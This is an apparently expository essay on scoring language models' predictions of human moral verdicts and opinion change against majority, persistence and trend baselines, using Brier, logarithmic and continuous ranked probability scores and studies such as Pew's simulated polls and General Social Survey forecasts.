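In the treatment-preference studies, the choice most patients made predicted an individual patient's choice about as well as people who knew the patient did. The same rule can be used for moral verdicts wherever poll results exist, and it requires no knowledge of the individual. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethical competence of language models and found that they focused mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. A high match rate means little without knowing how often the most common human answer would also have matched.

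### The commonest answer and the random other person

The majority baseline has two forms. An evaluator can predict that everyone will give the most common answer to a question, or use the measured share of people who give that answer as the predicted probability. Both forms use the share for the particular verdict, so they are harder to beat than the base-rate baseline, which uses one frequency for all verdicts.

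Many studies compare an AI system with another person, which is a much weaker test than comparing it with the most common answer. If a share s of people endorse a verdict, two people drawn at random agree with probability s² + (1 − s)². For s = 0.7, they agree 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09), whereas the most common answer matches a randomly chosen person's answer 70% of the time.

| Predictor, when 70% endorse | Correct guesses | Brier score |
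|---|---|---|
| A random other person's answer, stated as certain | 58% | 0.42 |
| The commonest answer, stated as certain | 70% | 0.30 |
| The share, stated as a probability of 0.7 | 70% | 0.21 |

The first and last rows are closely related. If an evaluator polls n people and states the share among them as her forecast for someone new, sampling error adds s(1 − s)/n to her expected Brier score, which becomes

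s(1 − s)(1 + 1/n)

This is 0.21 with a very large poll, 0.231 with ten people, and 0.42 with one person. Asking one other person is the same as taking a poll of one and treating the result as certain.

A system also needs little skill to match a random person's answer more often than another person would. If people split 70–30 between two answers, a system that gives the most common answer with probability a will match a random person with probability 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a). Two random people agree 58% of the time, and the system exceeds that rate if a is above 0.7, so it only has to side with the majority more often than people do.

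### GPT-5.4 against another person's choice

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, used the random-other-person comparison. They wrote 28 short accounts of completed lives, varied details such as income and age at death, and showed them in pairs to 2,907 Americans, who chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 chose from the same pairs. The choices reflect personal preferences rather than moral verdicts, but the comparison works the same way.

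The choices of two people who saw the same pair had a correlation of 0.22. Because each story was about equally likely to be chosen, a correlation of r corresponds to agreement of (1 + r)/2, or 61% here. The correlation between GPT-5.4 and a person was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first, which corresponds to agreement of 66% and 68%. The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, a result Abdel Haq and colleagues call striking.

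This result doesn't mean that the model knows people better than people know one another. Some participants saw a pair again four weeks later and made the same choice 74% of the time. From these figures the researchers estimated that people answered as if at random 30% of the time, and that on an average pair 80% of people really preferred one story. The random answers reduce this majority to 71% in the recorded choices, so someone who always named the majority's choice would have been right about 71% of the time, three to five percentage points more often than GPT-5.4. The model seems to be a slightly imperfect guide to the typical American. It picked the majority's choice in an estimated 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning, though neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 100%. Telling it a respondent's age, sex, family situation and answers to eight questions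 about attitudes did not meaningfully improve its predictions.

Nobody could have used the majority baseline here, though, because the study collected only about 1.5 answers to each of its 21,270 distinct pairs. The 71% therefore comes from a statistical model rather than a count of votes. A system that can estimate the majority's answer to a question nobody has polled is useful even if it never beats a real poll. But the claim that a system can predict the public needs separate evidence from the claim that it can predict a person.

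GPT-5.4's consistency would also be a poor measure of its confidence. Asked the same question twice, it gave the same direct answer about 92% of the time. Treating this as 92% confidence in each prediction would give a Brier score of about 0.29, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, because people agreed with the model only 66% of the time.

### Accuracy and the Serbian social media study

Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) had a measured baseline in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions*. They showed 56 invented posts about politics, news, entertainment and everyday life to 1,511 Serbian adults, who said whether they would like, dislike, comment on or share each one, or do nothing. The researchers turned each participant's survey answers into a short description and had 27 language models predict that person's reactions.

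The models matched 70.7% of reactions on average. But the study scored each of the five possible reactions separately, as present or absent, and most reactions are usually absent. People shared a post less than 3% of the time, so always predicting "no share" is right more than 97% of the time. Predicting that all five reactions will be absent scores 79.3%, although no participant could have answered that way, since a person who did nothing had to select "no reaction". Answers that participants could have given also score well. Calculated from the published frequencies, always predicting only a "like" scores 76.9%, just above the best model's 76.3%, and always predicting "no reaction" scores 71.4%.

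The second experiment removed this problem by keeping only the cases in which a participant had liked or disliked a post. The four best models from the first experiment had to predict which. Always predicting "like" would have been right 69.7% of the time. The leading model, GPT-5.2, was right 67.0% of the time, which is below that baseline but well above the 57.8% expected from randomly guessing "like" as often as participants chose it.

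Bojić and colleagues argue against concluding that GPT-5.2 does worse than a trivial rule. They prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between a yes/no prediction and a yes/no outcome. The coefficient is zero for any constant prediction, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.29. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on likes (69.4%) and dislikes (61.5%), was 65.5%, compared with 50% for always saying "like".

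The two kinds of measure fit together once the predictions become probabilities. When GPT-5.2 predicted "like", people liked the post 80.5% of the time. When it predicted "dislike", they still liked it 53.3% of the time. So "like" was the better guess in both cases, and the model could not improve on the majority baseline's share of correct guesses. It did separate posts that a person would very probably like from those that were nearly a toss-up, and a Brier score rewards that if the forecaster states 0.805 and 0.533 instead of 1 and 0:

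| Predictor | Correct guesses | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 57.8% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2, answers taken as certain | 67.0% | 0.33 |
| Always "like", stated as certain | 69.7% | 0.30 |
| Always 0.697 | 69.7% | 0.211 |
| GPT-5.2, relabelled as 0.805 or 0.533 | 69.7% | 0.194 |

The improvement from 0.211 to 0.194 is a skill of about 8%, which is the square of the Matthews coefficient of 0.29. For a yes/no prediction, resolution divided by uncertainty equals the squared Matthews coefficient, and this is the most skill that relabelling can achieve against the base rate. A coefficient of 0.29 therefore corresponds to a rather small gain.

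A simple statistical classifier that used the words in the post and the participant's description did better than the language models, with a coefficient of 0.36 and a Brier score of 0.200. Bojić and colleagues take its lower Brier score as evidence of better calibration. Much of the difference probably arises because the language models had to answer "like" or "dislike" instead of stating a probability.

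The study lacks a majority baseline for each post. "Always like" uses one answer for all 56 posts, although some must have been much less popular than others. The classifier was trained on other reactions from the study, probably including other people's reactions to the same posts, so it may largely have learned which posts were popular. GPT-5.2 did not have those data but might still have predicted which posts were popular. Giving it a full description of the participant instead of only demographic facts changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so there is little sign that its predictions depended on detailed knowledge of individuals.

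### Correlation with average moral ratings

Correlation is the usual measure when the outcome is an average moral rating. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the best-known result, in which Dillion and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's average ratings across 464 scenarios. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person. Over such a range, a model can achieve a high correlation by matching large differences in severity that nobody disputes.

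According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), a study led by Matthew Grizzard compared predictions from GPT-4o and an older model with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The correlation was high, but the predictions differed clearly from the human average on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. One model gave only 9 distinct ratings and the other 16, compared with 57 among the human averages. Both models are old, and newer ones may not make these particular errors, but a high correlation still doesn't show that predictions are close to people's actual ratings.

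Correlation is unaffected by stretching or shifting the scale, so it can't detect this kind of exaggeration. Suppose that 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of people endorse five verdicts, and a system forecasts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The correlation is a perfect 1. The average Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.23 is unavoidable uncertainty about individuals and 0.02 is the penalty for exaggeration. Forecasting 50% for every verdict also scores 0.25. In general, a system that doubles every verdict's distance from the average loses exactly as much through miscalibration as it gains through resolution.

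An average rating also hides disagreement. A mean at the midpoint of the scale may come from an indifferent public or a bitterly split one, and a forecast for an individual should be very different in the two cases.

### Average error in simulated polls

Polls report how many people gave each answer. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Pew Research Center found that the digital twins it built with Claude Opus 4.6 missed these shares by 12 percentage points on average, and that the average error exceeded 15 points on about 28% of nearly 300 questions. A 12-point error adds 0.0144 to the expected Brier score on a yes/no question, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how individuals will answer. But many moral controversies are split more evenly than 62 to 38, and on those a forecaster with no information who says 50% would be off by less than 12 points.

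Abortion shows how the choice of measure can reverse the verdict. Pew's simulated respondents put the share who want abortion legal in all or most cases at 62%, against 60% among real Americans. As a forecast of that majority, this is excellent. The four separate answers look different. The last column gives the multi-category Brier score for a randomly chosen American, after rescaling the rounded percentages to add up to 100:

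| Forecast | Legal in all cases | Legal in most | Illegal in most | Illegal in all | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual shares | 23% | 37% | 28% | 11% | 0.714 |
| Simulated respondents | 13% | 49% | 37% | 0% | 0.760 |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.750 |

The simulation scores slightly worse than a forecast that gives each of the four answers 25%. Its logarithmic score would be infinite if the 0% it gave one answer is exact, because 11% of people chose that answer. Almost half of the questions had at least one answer that no simulated respondent chose. Where "not sure" was available, real people were about four times as likely as simulated respondents to choose it. On this question, the simulated public was too certain and chose moderate answers too often, but the direction of such errors depends on the model. On a subset of questions, GPT-5.1 made Americans look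 more extreme than they are, while Claude Opus 4.6 made them look more moderate.

Some of this may be due to the method. Pew Research Center had the model answer as one panel member at a time, using demographics and 71 earlier answers about attitudes and opinions, to see which groups the model got wrong. Pew notes that asking a model directly for the overall shares generally gives more accurate totals. An evaluator who wants an AI system to stand in for a missing poll should therefore ask for the shares directly.

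### Scoring a whole distribution of moral verdicts

In 2020, Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi had models predict how people's moral verdicts on a story were distributed. Their project, Scruples, collected 32,000 real-life stories from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 625,000 verdicts from other users. Scruples scores the predictions by cross-entropy, which is the expected logarithmic score when one of the recorded verdicts is drawn at random.

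Even a perfect forecast of the shares scores above zero. For example, it scores 0.611 if 70% of readers blame the author. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the best score any system could achieve on their data, to separate a model's errors from disagreement among the public. The language models of the time scored much worse than this estimate.

Estimating this limit from only a few votes makes it look too low, because small samples exaggerate agreement. With n voters, the observed value of s(1 − s) is on average 1 − 1/n times the true value. If 70% of the public would blame the author but only five people vote, the apparent best Brier score averages 0.168 instead of the true 0.21. A system with perfect knowledge of public opinion would then seem to have considerable room for improvement. Lourie and colleagues addressed this by fitting a Bayesian model to the votes, which allows for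 uncertainty in each story's true shares.

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, avoided it mostly by using more votes. They used 135 dilemmas from the same forum, with at least 50 verdicts each and 54,827 in total. They reduced the verdicts to two, according to whether the dilemma's author was at fault, and defined a dilemma's controversy as the share of voters in the minority, which is also the error rate of the majority baseline. They deliberately included many controversial dilemmas, so an equally good forecaster would be less accurate on their set than on an ordinary sample from the forum.

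### From immediate answers to reflective endorsement

All these outcomes are immediate answers. Some participants in the life-preferences study answered again four weeks later, but the study gave them nothing new to think about in between. How well the current majority predicts what people will endorse on reflection depends on how reflection changes their answers.

If reflection mostly removes careless answers, the majority should grow. In the life-preferences study, the recorded majority was 71% and the estimated settled majority was 80%, so a forecaster who expects reflection to remove the random answers should predict 80%. Majority opinion also helps predict a person's later answer when their first answer is known. Suppose that settled opinion on every pair of stories is split 80 to 20 and that everyone answers at random 30% of the time. Someone who gave the majority answer will repeat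 it 82% of the time. Someone who gave the minority answer will repeat it 56% of the time, because a larger share of minority answers are random. A persistence baseline that gives everyone a 74% chance of repeating their answer scores 0.190, and one that uses these two probabilities scores 0.176. The baseline should include this improvement, because an AI system could get it by learning what most people think, without modeling how they reason.

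Short challenges seldom overturn a clear majority. In *Just wrong?*, participants judged acts such as stealing a drug to save a life, both before and after they had to defend their views. In ten of the 13 comparisons, more than half of the participants initially called the act wrong, and in all ten more than half still did afterwards. The most common answer changed in only one comparison, in a group of 42 people whose initial favourite had 45% support. When opinion is that evenly divided, a forecaster should not rely on today's leading answer, and she can avoid doing so by stating its share of support as a probability.

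Learning what the majority thinks can change people's minds. Chen and colleagues asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from their set, showed some of them how Reddit users had voted, without arguments, and asked again. Among people who saw the split, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of those who saw nothing about other people's views. These changes were more common when more voters disagreed with the participant. But many others became more confident. Today's majority should therefore predict later judgments better after a group discussion than after private thought. The influence of majority opinion is another reason to keep forecasts sealed.

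The majority baseline is most likely to fail when people hold the common view for a reason that reflection will remove. If 65% of people accept a farming practice because they believe it causes the animals no pain, and reflection includes good evidence that it does cause pain, 65% is a poor forecast of how many will still accept it. A majority view is also easily changed if the people who hold it have never considered the question or have heard the arguments on only one side. A forecaster can beat the baseline in these cases by working out why people hold their views. Majorities can also change over years without any organised reflection.

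### Whose majority

A forecaster can use the majority view in a nation, in a subgroup, or among people who otherwise resemble the participant. The share of a smaller group that endorses a verdict is more relevant but less precisely estimated. Suppose 60% of a country endorses a verdict, with 75% support in one half of the population and 45% in the other. Forecasting 60% for everyone scores 0.24, and using each half's own share scores 0.2175. But if each half's share is estimated from n people, sampling error adds about 0.2175/n to the second score, so the subgroup shares improve the forecast only with at least ten people in each half. With fewer, a weighted average of the subgroup and national shares is a better forecast.

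Real subgroups often differ less than this, and in Park and colleagues' simulations, using demographic facts improved on predicting the most common answer by only about one percentage point. People who gave similar answers to related questions are likely to be a better reference group. The Serbian study offers some support for this. When a participant's description included an attitude relevant to a news or political post, GPT-5.2 and the other models correctly identified 66% of dislikes, up from 57%. Related information made little difference for entertainment posts.

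Language models tend to exaggerate how much groups differ. In Pew's simulation, 95% of Republicans and people who lean Republican had a favourable view of Israel, when the true figure was 58%. The simulation got the majority right, but as a forecast for individual Republicans its 95% would score 0.38, much worse than a forecast of 50%. It also had 86% of Democrats and Democratic leaners calling billionaires bad for the country, when 45% actually held that view. These errors may be worse where models have less text to learn from. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass and the results reveal a key blind spot* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study that found models overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of other cultures. For a participant in Lagos or Jakarta, the baseline should therefore be a local poll, even a small one, rather than a model's estimate of local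 opinion.

Researchers have to choose the reference group in advance, as they do with subsets of cases, because the majority opinion on a verdict may differ between Reddit users, American adults and people of the participant's own religion.

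## Trend extrapolation: forecasting moral attitudes in the General Social Survey

The share of General Social Survey respondents who said that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" rose from 11% in 1973 to 42% in 2010 and 62% in 2021. When opinion moves this far, today's majority is a poor forecast of the majority ten years from now. The natural alternative is a trend baseline, which makes a numerical forecast by assuming that opinion will keep moving as it has been.

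Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, tested language models against four such baselines:

- The last value. This is persistence for a whole population rather than for one person.
- A straight line, which ordinary regression fits to the earlier surveys.
- ARIMA(1,1,0), a standard time-series model that predicts each change as a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is one half, a rise of five points leads to a forecast rise of two and a half.
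- Exponential smoothing with a trend, which estimates a current level and a current slope and gives recent surveys the most weight in both.

The work is a single-author preprint from February 2026 that no journal has reviewed. It still merits attention because few people have tried to score a language model on moral opinions that formed after its training ended. The model had to predict the share of Americans who would give a certain answer to the survey. The survey interviews different people each time and asks for their immediate answers, so the test doesn't measure how well the model forecasts what people would endorse on reflection.

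### From 2010 to 2024

In the first test, Ghenis gave an OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the survey results up to 2010 and asked for a single percentage for 2024. The table of results covers 16 questions, including ones on abortion, premarital sex, the death penalty and trust in other people. The model's forecasts were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for forecasts that repeated the 2010 value.

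About 11 of the 14 years in this forecast had already passed when the model's training text ended in September 2021. A fair persistence baseline would use the 2018 survey, the last before the pandemic, whose results were public long before the training text ended. Ghenis gives the 2018 values for five of the questions. On those five, repeating the 2018 value is off by 4.6 points on average, while the model is off by 9.8.

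The model forecast that 56% would accept premarital sex in 2024, when 62% had already accepted it in 2018, which suggests that it wasn't repeating memorised survey results. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) uses a similar check. If models had memorised a survey, their predictions should be almost exact, and the study tests for memorisation by removing or altering the information in the prompt and seeing whether the answers change. But inexact answers don't rule out leakage, because a model can learn from thousands of newspaper articles that Americans became more relaxed about marijuana after 2010 without memorising any percentages.

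Ghenis also reports that the model got the direction of change right on 15 of the 16 questions, but the table marks two as wrong. One is the share of people who call themselves liberal, which was 29% in both years, so there was no change to predict. The other is opposition to the death penalty, which rose from 32% to 40% while the model predicted a fall to 30%. For nearly every question, Ghenis tracked the share giving the liberal answer, and 13 of the 16 shares rose. Someone who predicted a rise every time would therefore have been right 13 times, only one fewer than the model.

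The same crude idea also does well on average error. Adding five points to every 2010 value gives an average of 6.9, and adding eight gives 6.1, slightly better than the model. Nobody in 2010 could have known that eight was a good choice, but the comparison shows how much of the model's advantage might come from the general liberal trend in American opinion alone.

The preprint's introduction reports that language models beat a straight line, ARIMA and exponential smoothing by a factor of 2.2, but its results section gives 1.44 and compares the model only with the last value. The larger figure probably comes from a comparison with the historical mean. *Simulating Values*, a book chapter about the same research, reports an average error of 4.8 points for GPT-4o's forecasts of 2024 from data up to 2021, against 7.2 for a straight line and 10.6 for the historical mean, and 10.6 divided by 4.8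 is 2.2. The historical mean is a very weak baseline for an opinion that has been rising for decades, because it predicts a return to the middle of the series. GPT-4o's advantage over the straight line is a factor of 1.5.

The chapter's comparison leaves out the persistence baseline, which uses the last observed value as the forecast. The preprint gives both the 2021 and 2024 figures for six of the 17 questions, and on those six, using the 2021 figure to forecast 2024 gives an average error of only 3.3 points. This makes the omission hard to excuse, though it doesn't prove that persistence beat GPT-4o overall, because it doesn't cover the other 11 questions.

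### GPT-4o and the reversal of 2024

The first table also leaves out same-sex relations, although Ghenis lists it among the survey questions. The cleaner test centres on that question. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a training cutoff of October 2023, and the survey's interviewers worked from April to December 2024, so the model could not have seen the result. Ghenis gave it six earlier values, ending with 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o forecast 69% for 2024, with a 90% interval from 66% to 72%, but the survey found 54.7%.

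| Forecast of acceptance in 2024 | Value | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 14.3 |
| Line through 2010 and 2021 | 67% | 12.8 |
| Last value (2021) | 62% | 7.3 |
| Regression line through all six values in the prompt | 61% | 5.9 |

Persistence beat both GPT-4o and the line through the two recent values. The regression in the last row came closest, but only by luck. Acceptance barely moved between 1973 and 1990, and these flat years pull the regression line below the 2021 value, so it forecasts a small drop. Because the choice of years can easily make a trend baseline look good or bad, an evaluator has to fix both the years and the method before seeing the outcome.

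GPT-4o could arguably have done better with what it knew. The survey's 2022 results, which showed acceptance at 61%, became public in May 2023, five months before the cutoff. The prompt left that figure out and described the model as a social scientist in 2021. If GPT-4o followed the instruction, it ignored evidence that the rise had stalled. The answer could not have leaked, but the test measures only how GPT-4o continues a series of six numbers, not all it might know about American opinion. Giving it the same numbers without the label would show whether the subject matter affected the forecast.

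### Whether opinion really fell

Some of the change might be due to how the survey reached people. It relied on face-to-face interviews until the pandemic. In 2021 it moved mostly online, and the response rate dropped from 60% to 17%, according to Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*. People may give franker answers to a web page than to an interviewer, and the 17% who respond may differ from the 60% who used to. This makes any comparison of 2018 with 2021 doubtful. It is a weaker explanation for what happened later, because Ghenis lists the same mainly web-based method for 2022 and 2024, and acceptance fell from 61% to 55% between those two surveys. (*Simulating Values* gives 72% for 2022, which would make the fall 17 points. That conflicts with the preprint.)

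A separate series of polls by Gallup (2026) supports the reversal. Gallup has asked nearly every year since 2001 whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable, most recently by telephone.

| Gallup, May of | 2010 | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 52% | 67% | 69% | 71% | 64% | 64% | 64% | 62% |

The margin of error for this question in 2026 is five points, so the difference between 64% and 62% could be sampling error. If the 2022 poll had a similar margin, the difference between the two polls has a margin of about seven points, and the fall of nine since 2022 exceeds it. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for four polls in a row at 64% or below after three at 66% or above. Gallup's question differs from the General Social Survey's, and its figure fell five points from 2021 to 2024, compared with seven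 for the General Social Survey, but in both series the long rise stopped and partly reversed.

In Gallup's figures, a line through 2010 and 2021 reaches 77% in 2026, which is 15 points too high, while the 2021 value is 7 points too high. Extrapolation would have done better than persistence a decade earlier. A line through 2001 (40%) and 2011 (56%) reaches 72% in 2021, three points too high, while repeating the 2011 value would have missed by 13. Extrapolation is therefore much more accurate while a trend lasts, but less accurate than persistence when the trend turns. A forecaster who wants credit for understanding moral change has to beat both baselines, and ideally to have some idea of when each will fail.

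### The continuous ranked probability score

The errors so far treat every forecast as a single number. GPT-4o also gave an interval, and a good score should take into account how sure it was. The continuous ranked probability score does this for quantities such as a percentage. It extends the ranked probability score, which breaks an ordered scale into yes/no questions and adds up their Brier scores, to a scale with infinitely many steps. For every threshold x, the question is whether the outcome will be x or lower. If F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gives to this, and y is the outcome, then

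continuous ranked probability score = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the outcome is x or lower and 0 if it is higher. The score is in the same units as the outcome, here percentage points, and for a forecast with no spread it is simply the absolute error. It is proper because each of the Brier scores inside it is proper.

To apply it to GPT-4o, read the interval from 66 to 72 as the middle 90% of a normal curve. Such an interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the centre, so the standard deviation is 3/1.645 = 1.8 points. The outcome of 54.7 lies 14.3 points below the centre, which is 7.8 standard deviations. For every threshold between 55% and about 65%, the forecast gave almost no chance to something that happened, and each of those thresholds costs the full penalty of 1 per point. For a normal curve with standard deviation σ and an outcome far from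 the centre, the total comes very close to

absolute error − σ/√π = 14.3 − 1.0 = 13.3

The logarithmic score uses the height of the curve at the outcome. For a normal curve it is

ln(σ√(2π)) + z²/2

where z is the number of standard deviations between the outcome and the centre. The second term is zero if the outcome falls exactly on the centre. At 7.8 standard deviations it is about 31. Claiming half as much spread improves this score by at most 0.69, when the outcome falls on the centre, so a forecaster would need more than 44 perfect hits at the narrower spread to make up for one such miss.

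The baselines need a spread too. Strimling and colleagues provide one from other data. They looked at 63 moral opinions in the General Social Survey, and over the four years to 2018 the typical change (the square root of the average squared change) was 4.8 points. Rounding this to 5 gives:

| Forecast for 2024 | Centre | Standard deviation | Continuous ranked probability score | Logarithmic score |
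|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 1.8 | 13.3 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o's centre with a wide spread | 69 | 10 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| Line through 2010 and 2021 | 67.5 | 5 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| Last value | 62 | 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

Persistence beats GPT-4o's forecast on both scores, but the scores mainly penalise different faults in that forecast. Under the logarithmic score, almost all of the penalty comes from overconfidence, and a wider spread removes most of it. Under the continuous ranked probability score, a wider spread recovers only four of the 13 points because the centre is still in the wrong place. The continuous ranked probability score seems the better main measure here, for the same reasons that favour the Brier score for yes/no verdicts.

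Ghenis reports that GPT-4o's continuous ranked probability score averages 3.15 points across 17 questions. For a forecast without any spread, this score equals the absolute error, so GPT-4o's average can be compared with the 3.3 points for using the last value as the forecast on the six questions with published figures. The two are about the same, even though the last-value forecast lacks a sensible spread, which would improve its score.

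### How often the intervals held the outcome

Interval coverage is a simpler check on overconfidence. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals. GPT-4o's 80% intervals contained only 10 of 17 outcomes (59%), when 13 or 14 would be expected. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 4% of the time if the questions were independent. They aren't, because the same people answered all of them, so the evidence of overconfidence is suggestive rather than strong. GPT-4o's 50% intervals were about right, containing 47% of outcomes.

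Coverage, like calibration, is only a diagnostic, because a forecaster can achieve it without making any useful forecasts. For example, a forecaster who gives an interval from 0 to 100% four times in five, and an extremely narrow one the fifth time, will have coverage of about 80%.

GPT-4o's interval for same-sex relations allowed a change of three points either way, which left hardly any room for opinion to change. The survey has averaged about 2,100 respondents a round. With samples of that size, even if no American changed their view, two rounds would differ by chance, and the difference would fall within about 2.4 points either way 90% of the time.

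Ghenis corrected the overconfidence with a technique from weather forecasting that multiplies the spread of every forecast by the same number. Ghenis chose 1.21, the multiplier that gave the best scores on the 2024 results, and *Simulating Values* says that the 80% intervals then achieved proper coverage. But because the 2024 results were used to choose the multiplier, they can't also serve as a test of it. An independent test would fit the multiplier to an earlier round, such as 2018, and apply it to 2024, or apply 1.21 to the next survey.

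The correction is also too small to fix the worst forecast. With a spread 21% larger, the 2024 figure for same-sex relations is still 6.5 standard deviations from the forecast. The original 90% interval would have had to be nearly five times as wide to include it. For marijuana, the corrected interval for 2050 runs from 57% to 103%. Strimling and colleagues avoid impossible percentages by working with log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), which can rise indefinitely while the percentage stays below 100%.

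### Models that have only read old text

Waiting for the next survey is the surest way to prevent leakage, but it yields only one test every two years. Telling a current model to ignore later events is quicker, but Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) explain in *Time Machine Experiments* that this is unreliable, because knowledge of those events can still affect answers to questions only indirectly connected with them. For example, it is hard to get a properly uncertain 1996 forecast of the legal fight over same-sex marriage from a model whose training data includes the outcome.

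The alternative is a model trained only on old text. Yakura and colleagues describe several. Talkie, among the largest, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. Its makers avoided using modern AI systems to transcribe scanned pages, because those systems can insert present-day facts into old documents. Such a model could forecast every round of the General Social Survey since 1972 with no risk that the results were in its training data.

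The test would be hard because more than 40 years separate the end of the training text from the first survey. Yakura and colleagues used Talkie to change how people today picture the past, and they warn that such a model's answers don't establish what people at the time believed. Books, newspapers and court reports over-represent people who wrote for a living. Talkie is also much smaller than current models, so a poor forecast might reflect a lack of ability more than a lack of foresight. Training it to hold a conversation could also let modern knowledge back in. For moral forecasting, a set of otherwise identical models with cutoffs in, say, 1990, 2000 and 2010 would be most useful. Each could forecast the following decade, so a reversal in one decade would no longer dominate the results.

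*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) trained language models on answers that 68,846 Americans gave to the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021, and used them to fill in results for years in which the survey had not asked a question. This is useful to historians and looks similar to forecasting, but filling a gap with data on both sides is far easier than continuing past the end of the data, and a turning point between two surveys will cause little error.

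### Social scientists against simple models

Social scientists have also struggled to beat these baselines. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports on two tournaments by the Forecasting Collaborative. In the first, 86 teams received past data and submitted 359 forecasts, each covering the next year month by month. They forecast political ideology, polarization, life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, racial bias, and bias about gender and careers.

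On average, the scientists were no more accurate than historical means, linear regressions or random walks (which forecast the last value). They also did not beat the combined forecast of 802 members of the public. The more accurate scientists had expertise in the particular subject, worked across disciplines, used simpler models and based their predictions on earlier data. None of the outcomes was strictly a moral verdict, and most attitudes have little time to change in a year, which favours forecasts of no change. Still, an AI system that matches social scientists on a task like this has only matched simple statistical methods.

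### Predicting change from moral arguments

One group of researchers has a record of beating both persistence and trend. Strimling and colleagues used the theory that opinion moves towards whichever side people can best defend with arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. Nearly everyone finds such arguments relevant, whereas arguments from authority, loyalty or purity mostly move conservatives. Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) had earlier used this theory to explain why opinion on gay rights changed so fast.

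To measure which side has the advantage, the researchers show people a moral question and a list of generic arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". Participants tick the arguments that support their own answer and the ones that they think the other side would use. For each argument about harm, fairness or liberty, the researchers take the share who ticked it for one side minus the share who ticked it for the other. The average of these differences is the argument advantage, which runs from −1 to 1. People who disagree about the question itself give nearly the same result. The forecast then moves the opinion's log-odds at a steady rate:

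log-odds later = log-odds now + (α + β × argument advantage) × time

The researchers estimate α and β from past trends over many questions at once. This is the method's main strength, because the trend in a single question is noisy. The method can also forecast answers to questions that no survey has asked.

| Forecast | Last value | Own trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
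| 2012 to 2018 | 44.7 | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| 2014 to 2018 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 2018 to 2021 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |

The figures are average squared errors, in squared percentage points. Over eight years, the forecast based on arguments had a skill of 0.56 relative to a forecast that repeated the last value. Over two years its skill was 0.26, almost the same as the trend forecast's, because opinions had moved so little that much of the measured change was sampling error.

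The first four rows are reconstructions, because the researchers measured the argument advantages after most of the change had happened. People may find it easier to think of fairness arguments for a view that has already won, which would be a subtler form of leakage. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Global directions of change in moral norms* that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

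The last row is a real forecast, registered before the survey results came out. Its skill against the last value was only 0.09, and it tied with the trend. It got the direction of change right for 68% of 60 questions, compared with 60% for the trend. Errors were well above average on free speech for people who advocate a military takeover, free speech for racists and the treatment of Black Americans, and somewhat above average on police violence. A police officer had murdered George Floyd a few months before the 2021 survey began, and a mob attacked the Capitol while it was under way. Without the 14 questions on these themes, the errors fall to 21.3 for the last value, 18.3 for the trend and 15.7 for the arguments, and the forecast gets the direction right 76% of the time. The researchers say they had not planned this analysis, and its results deserve less weight because with hindsight one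 can find an event to explain most large misses.

Evidence from other countries is fairly strong. In the 2025 study, argument advantage correlated at 0.63 with the direction and speed of change on 33 issues in 94 societies. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and rose fastest, with the odds of acceptance growing by a factor of 1.9 per decade. At that rate, acceptance would rise from 50% to 66% in ten years. Equal rights for immigrants were the clear exception, because support for them fell despite one of the largest argument advantages on the list.

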